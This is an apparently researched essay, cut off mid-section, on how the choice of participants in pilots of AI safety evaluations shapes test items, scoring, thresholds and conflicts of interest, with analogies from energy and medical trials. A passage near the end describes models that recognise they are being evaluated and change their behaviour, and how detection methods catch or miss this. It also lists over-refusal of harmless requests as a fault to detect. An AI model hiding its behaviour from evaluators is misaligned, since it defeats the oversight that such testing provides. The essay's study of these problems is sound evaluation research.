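# Choosing who takes part in the pilot of an AI safety evaluation

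## What a pilot settles before an evaluation becomes a standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, used seven applications from five organisations to try out a new method for assessing the risks of AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which combined three everyday tasks, such as planning a meal, with three kinds of testing. NIST called the trial a pilot and has continued to develop the method.

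An AI safety evaluation is a procedure for finding out how an AI system could cause harm, and how easily. Evaluators give the system questions or tasks, judge its responses and turn those judgements into a score. A pilot is a small first trial of such an evaluation, which its organisers run to test and revise the method before anyone adopts it. A standard is a published, agreed specification of how to test or do something, and contracts and laws may cite it. Standards bodies are organisations that write or maintain standards or measurement methods, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), CEN-CENELEC in Europe and NIST. A pilot can include only a few systems, so whoever chooses them also limits what the organisers can learn from the pilot.

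### From draft to standard

Somebody drafts an evaluation method, tries it on a few systems, revises it and publishes it, and later other people write it into contracts, laws or further standards, though in practice these steps overlap. The first version of *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) is dated 21 May 2024. A revision on 5 June made all three kinds of testing compulsory for every application, and a third version came out on 16 August, a day after registration was due to open. The pilot report followed in November 2025. In September 2026, 28 months after the first plan, NIST published a planning manual for people who want to run similar evaluations.

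A laboratory's manual is still not a standard in ISO's sense. A proposal for a new ISO standard first goes to a three-month vote of the national standards bodies on the relevant committee. A simple majority of the participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then usually writes the draft. Other standards bodies differ in the details, but the AI Standards Hub, an information service on AI standardisation, finds the same six broad stages in all of them, starting with a check that the work is needed.

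NIST is also trying to contribute to this process from outside, through its "zero drafts" project. It publishes a concept paper, collects comments, writes a draft, revises it over further rounds and hands the result to a standards body, where it expects the text to change again. A comment round differs from a pilot, however. The public had 60 days to comment on NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on how to design AI assessments. Readers of a draft can spot an unclear definition, but they are much less likely to discover that two trained judges will disagree about the same chatbot answer.

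Singapore has drawn on trials to propose a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. The proposal builds on the country's testing toolkits and its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a national testing programme, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). ISO lists the proposal as an approved work item with a draft prepared by a working group.

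An evaluation method starts to cost people money once contracts or laws cite it. The law firm Fenwick's *NIST Releases Overview of Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* notes that a customer may have to carry out evaluations such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) before a model provider will cover the customer's legal losses. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes state laws, federal bills and industry proposals that call for outside assessment. Some of these call for organisations that would certify models against set requirements. It also reports that New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. A mistake in an evaluation's scope is easier to correct in a draft than after a statute depends on it.

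### The decisions a pilot can fix

The first thing a pilot settles is which test items to keep. NIST (2025) waited until testing in its pilot had ended to match its questions to the qualities it wanted to measure. It now plans to match them while writing the questions, and to explore giving some answers more weight than others.

A pilot also needs to settle how answers are scored. NIST's annotators, who read and labelled the conversations, could not determine in 111 of 964 judgements whether an application had broken its rules. The wording of the question or the annotators' training may explain such a result as much as the applications do. Automated judges need the same scrutiny. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, runs a safety benchmark in which a group of AI models labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that they tuned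 those models to let few unsafe answers through, and accepted in exchange that the models would wrongly flag many safe ones.

Then there is the threshold, the score at which a test counts a system as passing, failing or needing safeguards. AILuminate shows how much this can depend on which other systems happen to take part. A system's score S is the percentage of its answers that the judges label unsafe. For most grades the benchmark uses a ratio:

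S* = S ÷ S(reference)

A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", anything between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, at 0.1% unsafe answers. The reference is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

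Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's system gives unsafe answers 3% of the time, and that the three best small open-weight systems score 0.8%, 1.2% and 2.4%. The reference is then 1.2%, the ratio is 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5, and the company gets "Fair". If the test leaves out the 0.8% system, the two best are then 1.2% and 2.4%, the reference rises to 2.4%, the ratio falls to 1.25, and the company gets "Good" for the same system. Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for people who must decide whether to buy, release or permit a system, so the choice of systems to test could affect those decisions.

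A pilot can also establish what access evaluators need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, calls for pilots that document minimum access requirements, trust assumptions and practical obstacles. ARIA asked only for a connection through which testers could send text and receive replies, and a way to reset the conversation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more demanding list from AEF-1, an existing standard for third-party evaluations. AEF-1 calls for at least open-ended querying and ideally access to the model's internal workings, along with enough computing power and time to repeat tests, and freedom over methods and the presentation of results. A pilot that only sends text to a chatbot does not show whether companies would grant the rest of that list.

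Although cost is the easiest of these to record, it is also the one most likely to be forgotten. ARIA's organisers told submitters to plan for up to 2,000 exchanges per task, and seven annotators produced 1,582 sets of labels for 508 conversations, about three for each. NIST expected a full-scale version to involve hundreds of red teamers and thousands of ordinary users. Budgeting for that requires knowing how many hours each conversation took in the pilot.

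A pilot's results cannot be used to judge the systems tested in it. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) argues that pilots of AI tools in social programmes are for finding practical problems, and that the flexibility that makes them good at this also makes their data unsuitable for firm conclusions about effectiveness. The same is true when the pilot is of an evaluation. If the organisers change a question in week three because it confused everybody, the evaluation improves, but systems tested before the change can no longer be fairly compared with those tested after it.

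### Five roles behind the word "participant"

Reports on pilots tend to use "participant" for anyone who took part. The word covers at least five roles, and a company that sells AI products has something different to gain in each.

| Role | What the holder does | What a company with its own AI product could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Puts forward a system for testing | A better score, by choosing or tuning the version it hands over |
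| Evaluator | Runs the test and judges the results | Lenient judgements of its own system, or harsh ones of a rival's |
| Author of the method | Writes the test items, scoring rules and thresholds | A test that suits its products |
| Funder | Provides money, staff, computing power or model access | Softer findings from people who need the support to continue |
| Voting committee member | Approves or rejects the text of a standard | Requirements that its products already meet |

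Real projects mix these roles. NIST was both author and evaluator for ARIA. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) lists the test scripts, testers, annotators and scoring method among the things NIST supplied. NIST left the choice of systems to their owners. But NIST (2024) also promised prospective participants that it would develop the metrics "in close collaboration" with them, which makes a submitter partly an author too.

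Staff of NVIDIA, Meta and Google, which all develop AI models, co-authored MLCommons's AILuminate, and a working group open to anyone settled its design by consensus. ISO's AI committee has since cited MLCommons benchmarks as examples in two standards on AI testing. MLCommons is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, which will include guidance on what makes a good benchmark, as a technical contributor without a vote. Only national standards bodies can vote. This limits MLCommons's power, though perhaps less than it seems to, since MLCommons itself repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room."

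Funding can be harder to see because it often comes as something other than money. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a benchmark that Masakhane, an African research community, designed and ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI gave free credits for using its models, and several co-authors had ties to a model provider. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, but OpenAI, whose models were being tested, could withhold credits from a future evaluation.

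Participants who are all called "evaluators" can do different work, and a plain list of them would not show the difference. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model.

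### Conflicts of interest, and three ways to handle them

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias how someone designs, runs or judges a test. A person with such a stake may still judge fairly, but outsiders often have no way to check.

As a submitter, the company whose system gives 3% unsafe answers badly wants a "Good", but everyone knows this and the company has no say in how the grade is calculated. Organisers still have to watch which version of the system it sends, but otherwise its self-interest does little damage. The risk is greater if one of its engineers joins the group that decides which small systems count towards the reference. The engineer might argue for a lower size limit, which would remove the system that scored 0.8%. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but it would also lift the engineer's employer from "Fair"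 to "Good", and nobody could tell from the argument alone which of these motivated the engineer.

Organisers can respond to the engineer's conflict of interest in three ways. With disclosure, the engineer declares the stake and keeps the role. Colleagues and readers can then discount the advice, but the engineer has as much influence as before. With recusal, the engineer steps aside from a particular decision but may keep other roles, for example by leaving the discussion of the reference and continuing to fix software. With exclusion, the organisers keep a person or organisation out of a role or out of the whole pilot.

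Recusal does not stop people from using what they already know. MLCommons keeps secret which models judge the answers in AILuminate and how it combines their judgements, because a developer who knew could build a filter that earned a perfect score without making the system perfectly safe. An engineer who has seen these details will still know them after recusal.

Exclusion has the greatest drawbacks, and their size depends on what the company is excluded from. If the organisers bar it from writing the method, they lose its expertise but can still test its system. If they bar it from the pilot, they also lose the system and whatever they would have learned about the test by using it. This distinction matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A rule that bars their staff from working on thresholds does not by itself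 exclude their models from the test.

### Research pilots and trials that lead to a standard

How strict to be also depends on how the results will be used. A research pilot is meant to improve a measurement method. In a pre-standard trial, the organisers plan from the start to pass the results to a standards body, which will use them to write requirements.

ARIA belongs to the first kind. Schwartz and colleagues state in their plan that the programme "is not for reporting, oversight or certification purposes", and the design document adds that NIST does not define thresholds or recommend one technique over another. Submitters could stay anonymous, and NIST mainly offered them information about how their own systems behaved. A company has only modest reasons to skew a test on those terms, but much stronger ones if the trial will produce a threshold that its customers may later write into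 contracts. Singapore's programme is closer to the second case, since its organisers have already taken their methods to ISO, although the committee there can still rewrite them.

The two are less distinct than their labels suggest. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is meant to inform future standards, although it certifies nothing. A company that joined as a research subject in 2024 may therefore find years later that it helped shape a rule for its own products, under conflict-of-interest arrangements that suited research. Organisers can reduce the problem by telling candidates before they sign up who will receive the results and whether the results could be used to set a threshold. They can also record who held which role, because a committee that later inherits the method will have no other way to find out.

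## Calculating which risks a pilot could reveal

Before a pilot starts, its organisers can estimate which faults they are likely to find with a given group of participants. They may miss a fault because none of the participating systems has it. They may also drop the test items that would have exposed it, or set the threshold from scores that have little to do with danger. The worked examples below use invented numbers, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real pilot.

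### The chance that a faulty system takes part

Suppose that ten developers exist, and that two of them have systems with a certain fault, such as helping with a cyberattack when the user splits the request into innocent-looking steps. The organisers choose five developers at random. Writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, there are C(10,5) = 252 possible groups, and C(8,5) = 56 of them contain neither faulty system. The chance of including at least one is

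1 − C(8,5) ÷ C(10,5) = 1 − 56 ÷ 252 = 78%

Evaluators can still miss the fault in a system they test. If the test catches it half the time, independently for each system, the chance of finding the fault is 50% in the 140 of the 252 groups that have one faulty system, and 75% in the 56 groups that have two. Overall, the organisers find the fault 44% of the time. They learn little from finding nothing, because that happens 56% of the time even when a fifth of all developers have the fault.

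More participants would help, though perhaps less than better testing would. Including eight developers instead of five raises the chance of finding the fault from 44% to 64%. Keeping five but using a test that catches the fault 90% of the time raises it to 72%.

Neither improvement helps if a rule bars the two developers whose systems have the fault, because the chance of finding it is then zero even if the other eight all join. The chance is also zero if the two cannot meet a technical requirement or simply decline, so the organisers cannot tell from the calculation alone whether conflict-of-interest rules caused a gap. Reluctance also lowers the chance sharply, though not to zero. If each of the two has a one-in-five chance of volunteering, and the test catches the fault half the time, the organisers have a 19% chance of finding it. To make that estimate, they need to know who declined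 as well as who joined.

It is optimistic to assume that participants are chosen at random, because pilots usually take whoever applies or accepts an invitation. Researchers in other fields have measured how much such early samples misled them.

### How weak systems make a hard item look useless

Organisers also use a pilot's results to decide which test items to keep. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, helps to show how this can go wrong. It gives each test-taker an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a system succeeds at an item is

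P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The larger a is, the more sharply the chance of success rises around that point. The item's information, a measure of how much one answer helps to pin down a system's ability, is

I = a²P(1 − P)

Take a task with a = 1.5 and b = 3, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a piece of software.

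| Ability of the system (θ) | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.024 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.56 |

The hard task is about 23 times as informative about a system at θ = 3 as about one at θ = 0. An easy task with b = 0 is the opposite, providing 0.56 units of information at θ = 0 and 0.024 at θ = 3. Organisers who pilot both tasks on weak systems will want to keep the easy one and drop the hard one. A test made up of these easy tasks would then need 23 times as many tasks as a test made up of hard ones to measure a system at θ = 3 with the same precision.

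If all five systems in a pilot are at θ = 0, there is a 95% chance that they all fail the hard task and so give identical results. That chance falls to 48% if one of the five is at θ = 3, and to 24% if two are.

Dropping items with identical results is normal practice. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They removed items on which every model got the same result, because these contain no information about differences within the group. These and the unanswered items made up only 188 of the 5,255 items. However, the models ranged from about one billion to about a trillion parameters, and a pilot with five similar systems could lose far more. The researchers also warn that a shortened test may not stay informative for future models.

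The sharpest items lose the most information when tested on models of the wrong ability. If the hard task's discrimination is a = 3 instead of 1.5, it gives 2.25 units of information at θ = 3 but only 0.001 at θ = 0. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) makes the general point that higher discrimination adds little when an item's difficulty is far from the model's ability. Some safety tests may depend heavily on a few sharp items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that most items in WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, separate models only weakly, while a small number separate them very well.

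Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, measured how much it matters which models researchers use to choose questions. They cut seven general benchmarks to a tenth of their length, using results from 30 models to pick the questions, and then predicted other models' full scores from the short versions. When the 30 were a fair cross-section, their best method had a typical error of 1.9 points. When the 30 came from the weaker half and the short versions were tested on the strongest 30% of models, the error rose to 11.4 points. When the researchers picked the questions at random instead, the error rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 points.

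Part of that increase comes from the formula that converts a score on the short test into a full-test score, since the researchers fitted it to weak models too. But the figure for a simpler method, which takes a weighted average of the chosen questions, also rose from 4.9 to 11.7 points. Careful selection with the wrong models was worse than choosing questions at random, although these were not safety tests and few pilots discard 90% of their items.

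The same experiments suggest that leaving out a developer matters less than leaving out a level of ability. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a family of models, such as Google's or Meta's, the error of their best method rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. But *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that using a different group of models to choose questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH lowered the agreement between the short and full rankings to 0.75 or 0.72, where 1 means the same order.

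Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place a benchmark's items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and find the widest gap between them, including at the ends of the scale. They prove that an improvement confined to a range no wider than this gap can go undetected, however many times evaluators rerun the test. If organisers drop every item above 0.7, they open a gap of 0.3 at the hard end, where a more capable system would be most likely to differ from the ones they tested.

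Organisers cannot solve the problem by fitting the statistical model to their own pilot, because five systems are far too few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves and fitted the statistical model to each half separately. The 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that even tens or hundreds of AI models can give much less precise estimates than large samples of people. Sun and colleagues got stable difficulty estimates from 12 AI models on most of their benchmarks, but they used a simpler statistical model in which all items discriminate equally, and deliberately chose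 systems from across the range of ability.

There is reason to doubt that the people who write the items could judge their difficulty instead. In its *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, published in February 2026, NIST estimated how hard the science questions in the benchmark GPQA-Diamond were for 22 models, and found only a weak relationship with the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

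Researchers could also try to predict a strong system's results on hard items from weaker systems' results on easier ones. That works only if success on hard items follows from overall ability. *CurveShift* (2026) proposes checking this by estimating each model's ability without the hard items, then testing whether newer models do better on the hard ones than that ability predicts. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) reports that models also differ systematically in which items they do relatively well on, so overall ability is an incomplete guide.

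It is therefore safer to keep hard items that nobody solved, mark them as untested, and try them again when a stronger system is available. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) does point out that an item far beyond every current model does not distinguish between them and still costs money to run. But easy items lose their value quickly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found many benchmark items that no longer challenged 72 models released after June 2024. If the pilot removes a test's hard items, the test may have little left to measure by the time it becomes a standard.

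### Thresholds set from the pilot's own scores

Suppose a test consists of 100 hacking tasks, so that a higher score means a more dangerous system. Five systems take part and complete 4, 6, 7, 9 and 14 tasks. The organisers decide that a system needs extra safeguards if it scores more than two standard deviations above the average. The average is 8 and the standard deviation is 3.8, so the threshold is

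8 + 2 × 3.8 = 15.6

Two frontier systems did not take part in the pilot. They would have completed 45 and 60 tasks, so both will need safeguards once the standard applies. If they had taken part, the average would have been 20.7 tasks, the standard deviation 22.4 and the threshold 65.4, so neither would have needed safeguards.

This rule gives a frontier developer a good reason to join, because its own high score raises the threshold. If the company whose system scored 14 withdraws before the organisers do the calculation, the threshold drops to 10.7, below its system's score. In a pilot of five systems, the rule can never flag a participant, because no member of a group of five can be more than 4 ÷ √5 = 1.79 standard deviations above the group's average. Even a system that completed all 100 tasks would stay below the threshold.

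15.6 could still be a poor threshold, because nobody has checked whether a system that completes 16 tasks is dangerous. A developer whose system completes 20 might have to pay for safeguards it does not need. The organisers would also have no data for setting a second, higher threshold, such as one above which a developer should not release the system.

They could instead ask security experts which tasks would give an attacker real help, and set the threshold at, say, 30 tasks. This threshold would stay the same whoever joined the pilot. The organisers would still want to test systems on both sides of it to check that those above are more dangerous than those below, which they could not do if the best system in the pilot scored 14.

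Cut-offs that depend on particular models are common. AILuminate's grades, for example, shift with the scores of the best small open-weight systems. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business judgement, used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to measure how hard its questions were. It set a limit of 60% on the share of the grading checklist that the model could satisfy, and labelled a question "hard" if the model satisfied 30% or less. A question labelled this way may not be hard for a stronger model.

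Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for improbable patterns of answers to detect models that behave differently because they know they are being evaluated. They set the cut-off at a percentile that would wrongly flag 10% of 171 genuine models, and they call the 10% a policy choice. That rate is for those models, so evaluators would need to check it again for a new model unlike any of them.

### Items kept because they defeat the strongest models

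Organisers who worry about losing hard items might keep only the items that the strongest models available to them fail, which would make the test unfair to those models.

A pilot with four systems might keep an item only if fewer than half of them solve it. System A's result then matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the item. In that case, the organisers drop the item if A solves it and keep it if A fails. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that under such rules, counting a model's own result in the selection can never raise its score on the remaining items, provided that evaluators score the same answers that were used for selection.

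Li also measured this penalty by repeating the selection many times on stored results, with randomly chosen groups of models. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, a model lost 4.07 points when eight models were used for filtering and 0.39 points when 96 were. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Many pilots use only about four models, and with four the loss on MMLU was almost 10 points.

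Collecting new answers removes only part of the penalty. When Li scored BigCodeBench models on answers to a different prompt format, which had not been used in the selection, about a third of the penalty remained. Related models were also affected slightly. When four of the eight models in a group came from one line, other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied group.

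The effect also appears in MMLU-Pro, a published benchmark that leaves out the MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li had results for five of those models, which scored 1.68 points lower on the remaining questions than similar models that were not used in the filtering. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, while Yi-6B gained about one. A later review removed more questions, so Li could not attribute the whole difference to the filter.

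Older experiments found larger disruptions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests against each of 18 models by training simple classifiers on what the model had learned and removing the questions these classifiers answered correctly. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on which model was used for filtering. When the filter used the same underlying model as the system under test, that system usually fell several places and never rose. Some of these ranking changes were probably noise, because many scores after filtering were close to what guessing would produce.

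*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a deliberately strict screen to collect 2,500 expert-level questions. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on four leading models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more if it had no images. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who chose the final set.

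Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at release were "partially by design". GPT-4o and o1, which were used in the screening, scored 2.7% and 8.0%. Of the models that were not used in the screening, Grok 2 scored 3.0% and o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. These scores alone do not show how much of the difference came from the screening, because the models also differed in ability.

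The conflict is clearer in *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of expert-level science. Its makers discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models solved, and say they expect the test to be biased against those models. A company that lends its best model to help select items may therefore make the test harder for itself than for its rivals.

Strict screening also tends to increase the share of faulty questions. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and 50 of them have a wrong official answer. The screening models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. The models' answers do not match the wrong official answers, so all 50 faulty questions remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

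Something like this may have happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of its public answers, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible answers in 16 of 99 physics questions. Neither source gives the error rate before screening, so how much the screening caused these problems is unclear. Reviewers also did not have to check a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

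A strong participant can also help distinguish very hard questions from questions with a wrong official answer. In a pilot on weak systems, the two look the same because every system fails both. A strong system may solve the hard question, and may give a well-argued answer to the faulty one that leads someone to check it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends a related check, looking for items on which the models that do well elsewhere do no better than the others. The pilot must include some strong models for this check to be possible.

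Selecting questions can also favour the models used to select them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that models from at least two of five families refused to answer. By the same logic as Li's proof, this should raise those models' scores. The paper checks for such a bias and does not regard it as systematic, noting that the two families with raised scores were already known for strong safety training. But the comparison group had only three models, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

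Some selection rules have little effect on the results. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied the cut-off for including questions in a test of social bias, and the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

The cleanest remedy is to choose items with one set of systems and score a different set. In a pilot with one or two frontier systems, this may leave no frontier system to score. The organisers can at least choose items for what they measure rather than for which systems fail them, and record which models' results influenced the choice, as Li recommends. Users of the finished standard can then treat those models' scores with more caution.

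### Risks that weaker systems can reveal

Excluding the frontier developers reduces what a pilot can find more when a fault is closely tied to capability. If only the two strongest of the ten developers have the fault, a pilot that bars them cannot find it. If the fault is equally likely to turn up in any two of the ten systems, barring the strongest two makes no difference, because any five participants have the same 78% chance of including at least one with the fault.

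Many harms require both willingness and skill, so the chance of harm is roughly the chance that a system agrees to a request multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds. A weak system that agrees to 40% of requests for help with a cyberattack and succeeds in 1% of those cases causes harm in 0.4% of requests, while a strong system that agrees to only 5% but succeeds half the time causes harm in 2.5%. If the organisers score only completed attacks, they can't distinguish a weak system that tries and fails from a strong one that refuses. If they instead score agreement and success separately, they can test the agreement measure on weak systems and need strong ones only for the success measure.

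| Possible problem | Can weaker systems reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Annotators disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules | Yes, if the systems give varied answers |
| A system refuses harmless requests | Yes |
| A system agrees to a harmful request that takes little skill, such as writing a threatening message | Yes |
| A system gives false answers | Partly: common myths yes, subtle errors in expert work mostly no |
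| A system helps to carry out a complex attack | No, because it lacks the skill |
| A judge cannot tell whether an expert-level answer is correct | No, because such answers rarely come up |
| A system recognises the test and changes its behaviour | Rarely, unless the organisers plant the fault |

Participants also need to vary in ways other than capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three separate factors, rather than a single safety ability, explained 77% of the differences between models on their eight benchmarks. The factors were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that did well on two of the tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones.

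Refusals can therefore cause the same problem as hard items. If all five participants are cautious chatbots that refuse every harmful request, the items about such requests will produce identical results and look useless, even if some of the chatbots are highly capable. Adding one permissive system, even a small, cheap one, would show that the items work, while adding an equally cautious frontier system might not.

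The last problem in the table is especially awkward because a system that recognises a test can distort all its other results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Checking for improbable answer patterns detected 80–100% of the models that were cautious only on some items, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% in both cases. A pilot could repeat this exercise on modest systems to show that evaluators can catch a model that follows a simple instruction to be cautious. However, a capable model that hides its behaviour without being told to could vary its answers more cleverly, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test one.

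## How far early participants have misled other fields

The 78% chance of including a faulty system depended on choosing participants at random. Organisers who take volunteers in a new field cannot know how much later participants will differ from those volunteers. Researchers could measure the difference in one American energy-saving programme, because the company behind it ran the same kind of trial at ten sites and then at 101 more.

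### The first ten sites of an energy programme

The company Opower sold electricity suppliers a two-page letter to send to their customers. The letter compared each household's energy use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and gave tips on using less. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) gathers the results of 111 trials of the letter at 58 suppliers, involving 8.6 million households. In each trial, the households that received the letter were chosen at random, so comparing them with the households that didn't gives a sound estimate of the savings at that site. If those savings failed to predict the savings at other sites, the likely reason was that the sites differed.

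The first ten sites had 508,295 households, which saved about 1.7% of their electricity in the first year. Allcott used their data to predict the average saving at the 101 later sites, using two alternative methods to correct for differences between households. The predictions were about 1.7% and 1.9%. The later sites saved 1.26%, so the predictions were a third to a half too high. In a national programme, that error would have been worth $560–920 million in the first year.

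Correcting the prediction for differences between households should have improved it but made it worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the first ten sites, and the later sites had more such homes, so the correction raised the forecast. Other differences between the sites, which the household data did not capture, mattered more. Allcott's forecasts for individual sites had no correlation with their actual savings.

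A random choice would have done much better. Savings varied from site to site with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. If Opower had drawn its first ten sites at random from the 111, their average would typically have differed from the average of the rest by

0.45 × √(1 ÷ 10 + 1 ÷ 101) = 0.15 points

The actual ten sites missed by at least 0.41 points, while even five random sites would typically have missed by only 0.21. Allcott found that the average of the sites that had joined became about as accurate as a random sample only when all but the last 10 to 30 were included.

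Part of the gap came from who signed up first. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to buy the letters, and their customers responded more strongly. Customers of investor-owned suppliers responded less, and many of those suppliers waited until others had reported good results and states had tightened their energy-saving rules. Many suppliers also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. When a supplier added another group of households, that group saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. But the supplier characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

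Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 energy suppliers to sign up the first ten, beginning with people they knew. The founders had little idea where the letter would work best, and the company would work with any supplier willing to pay. No conflict-of-interest rule kept the later suppliers out. A group of volunteers can therefore be badly skewed without anyone being barred or anyone intending it. This is a reason not to blame conflict-of-interest rules for every gap in an AI pilot, although we can't tell from an energy programme how much such rules matter in AI.

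An AI pilot could easily go wrong in the same way. A developer with a strong safety team and a well-documented product has less to fear from taking part, and it may start with its best product, much as the suppliers started with their heaviest users. The organisers would then overestimate how easy the evaluation is to run and how safe the typical system is. A pilot could also make the evaluation look less useful than it is. Allcott points out that organisations willing to try a new programme may already run similar ones, leaving less for the new one to achieve. Likewise, a useful safety test could find nothing if the pilot's participants have already fixed the faults it is designed to detect.

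The size of Opower's error can't be used to estimate the size of an AI pilot's. Opower's letter was almost the same everywhere, the households generally did not know anyone was studying them, and only about 0.6% of recipients opted out in the first year. An AI developer, however, knows about the test, can refuse it and has time to prepare.

The small number of frontier developers does give AI organisers one advantage. Suppose ten developers have one system each, five of them join, and a perfect test finds a fault in one of the five systems. Between one and six of the ten systems then have the fault. If two more developers join and neither system has it, the range narrows to between one and four. This calculation needs no assumptions about why anyone volunteered. In a larger field, the range would be too wide to be useful. Evaluators of an American job-training programme approached 200 sites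 and 16 agreed, so if one of the 16 had a problem, anywhere from one to 185 of the 200 could have had it.

Allcott suggests putting extra effort into recruiting reluctant partners, or choosing sites at random within groups that differ in ways likely to matter. Extra recruiting effort suits frontier developers, because the organisers learn so much from each additional one. Deployers are suited to random selection, since there are enough of them to sort by size or industry before drawing names.

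### Medical tests tried on clear cases

Organisers who distrust volunteers may instead choose some participants they know are good and some they know are bad. Medical researchers have often evaluated diagnostic tests this way, by comparing people who are clearly ill with people who are clearly healthy. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the problem in 1978. Doctors can usually tell those two groups apart without a test. They need one for patients whose illness is mild or early, and for patients with similar symptoms from another cause. The resulting error is called spectrum bias, because the study leaves out the middle of the patient spectrum.

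A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the illness whom it clears. Suppose a test flags 90% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones.

| Severe cases among the ill | Mild cases among the ill | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 ill people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 200 |
| 20% | 80% | 74% | 260 |
| 0% | 100% | 70% | 300 |

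The test is the same in every row. If researchers try it only on severe cases, a clinic where four out of five cases are mild will miss 2.6 times as many patients as the study led it to expect.

Specificity can suffer as well. Say the test wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, but 15% of people who have similar symptoms and a different illness. Researchers often combine both kinds of error in a single figure, the diagnostic odds ratio:

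DOR = (sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)) × (specificity ÷ (1 − specificity))

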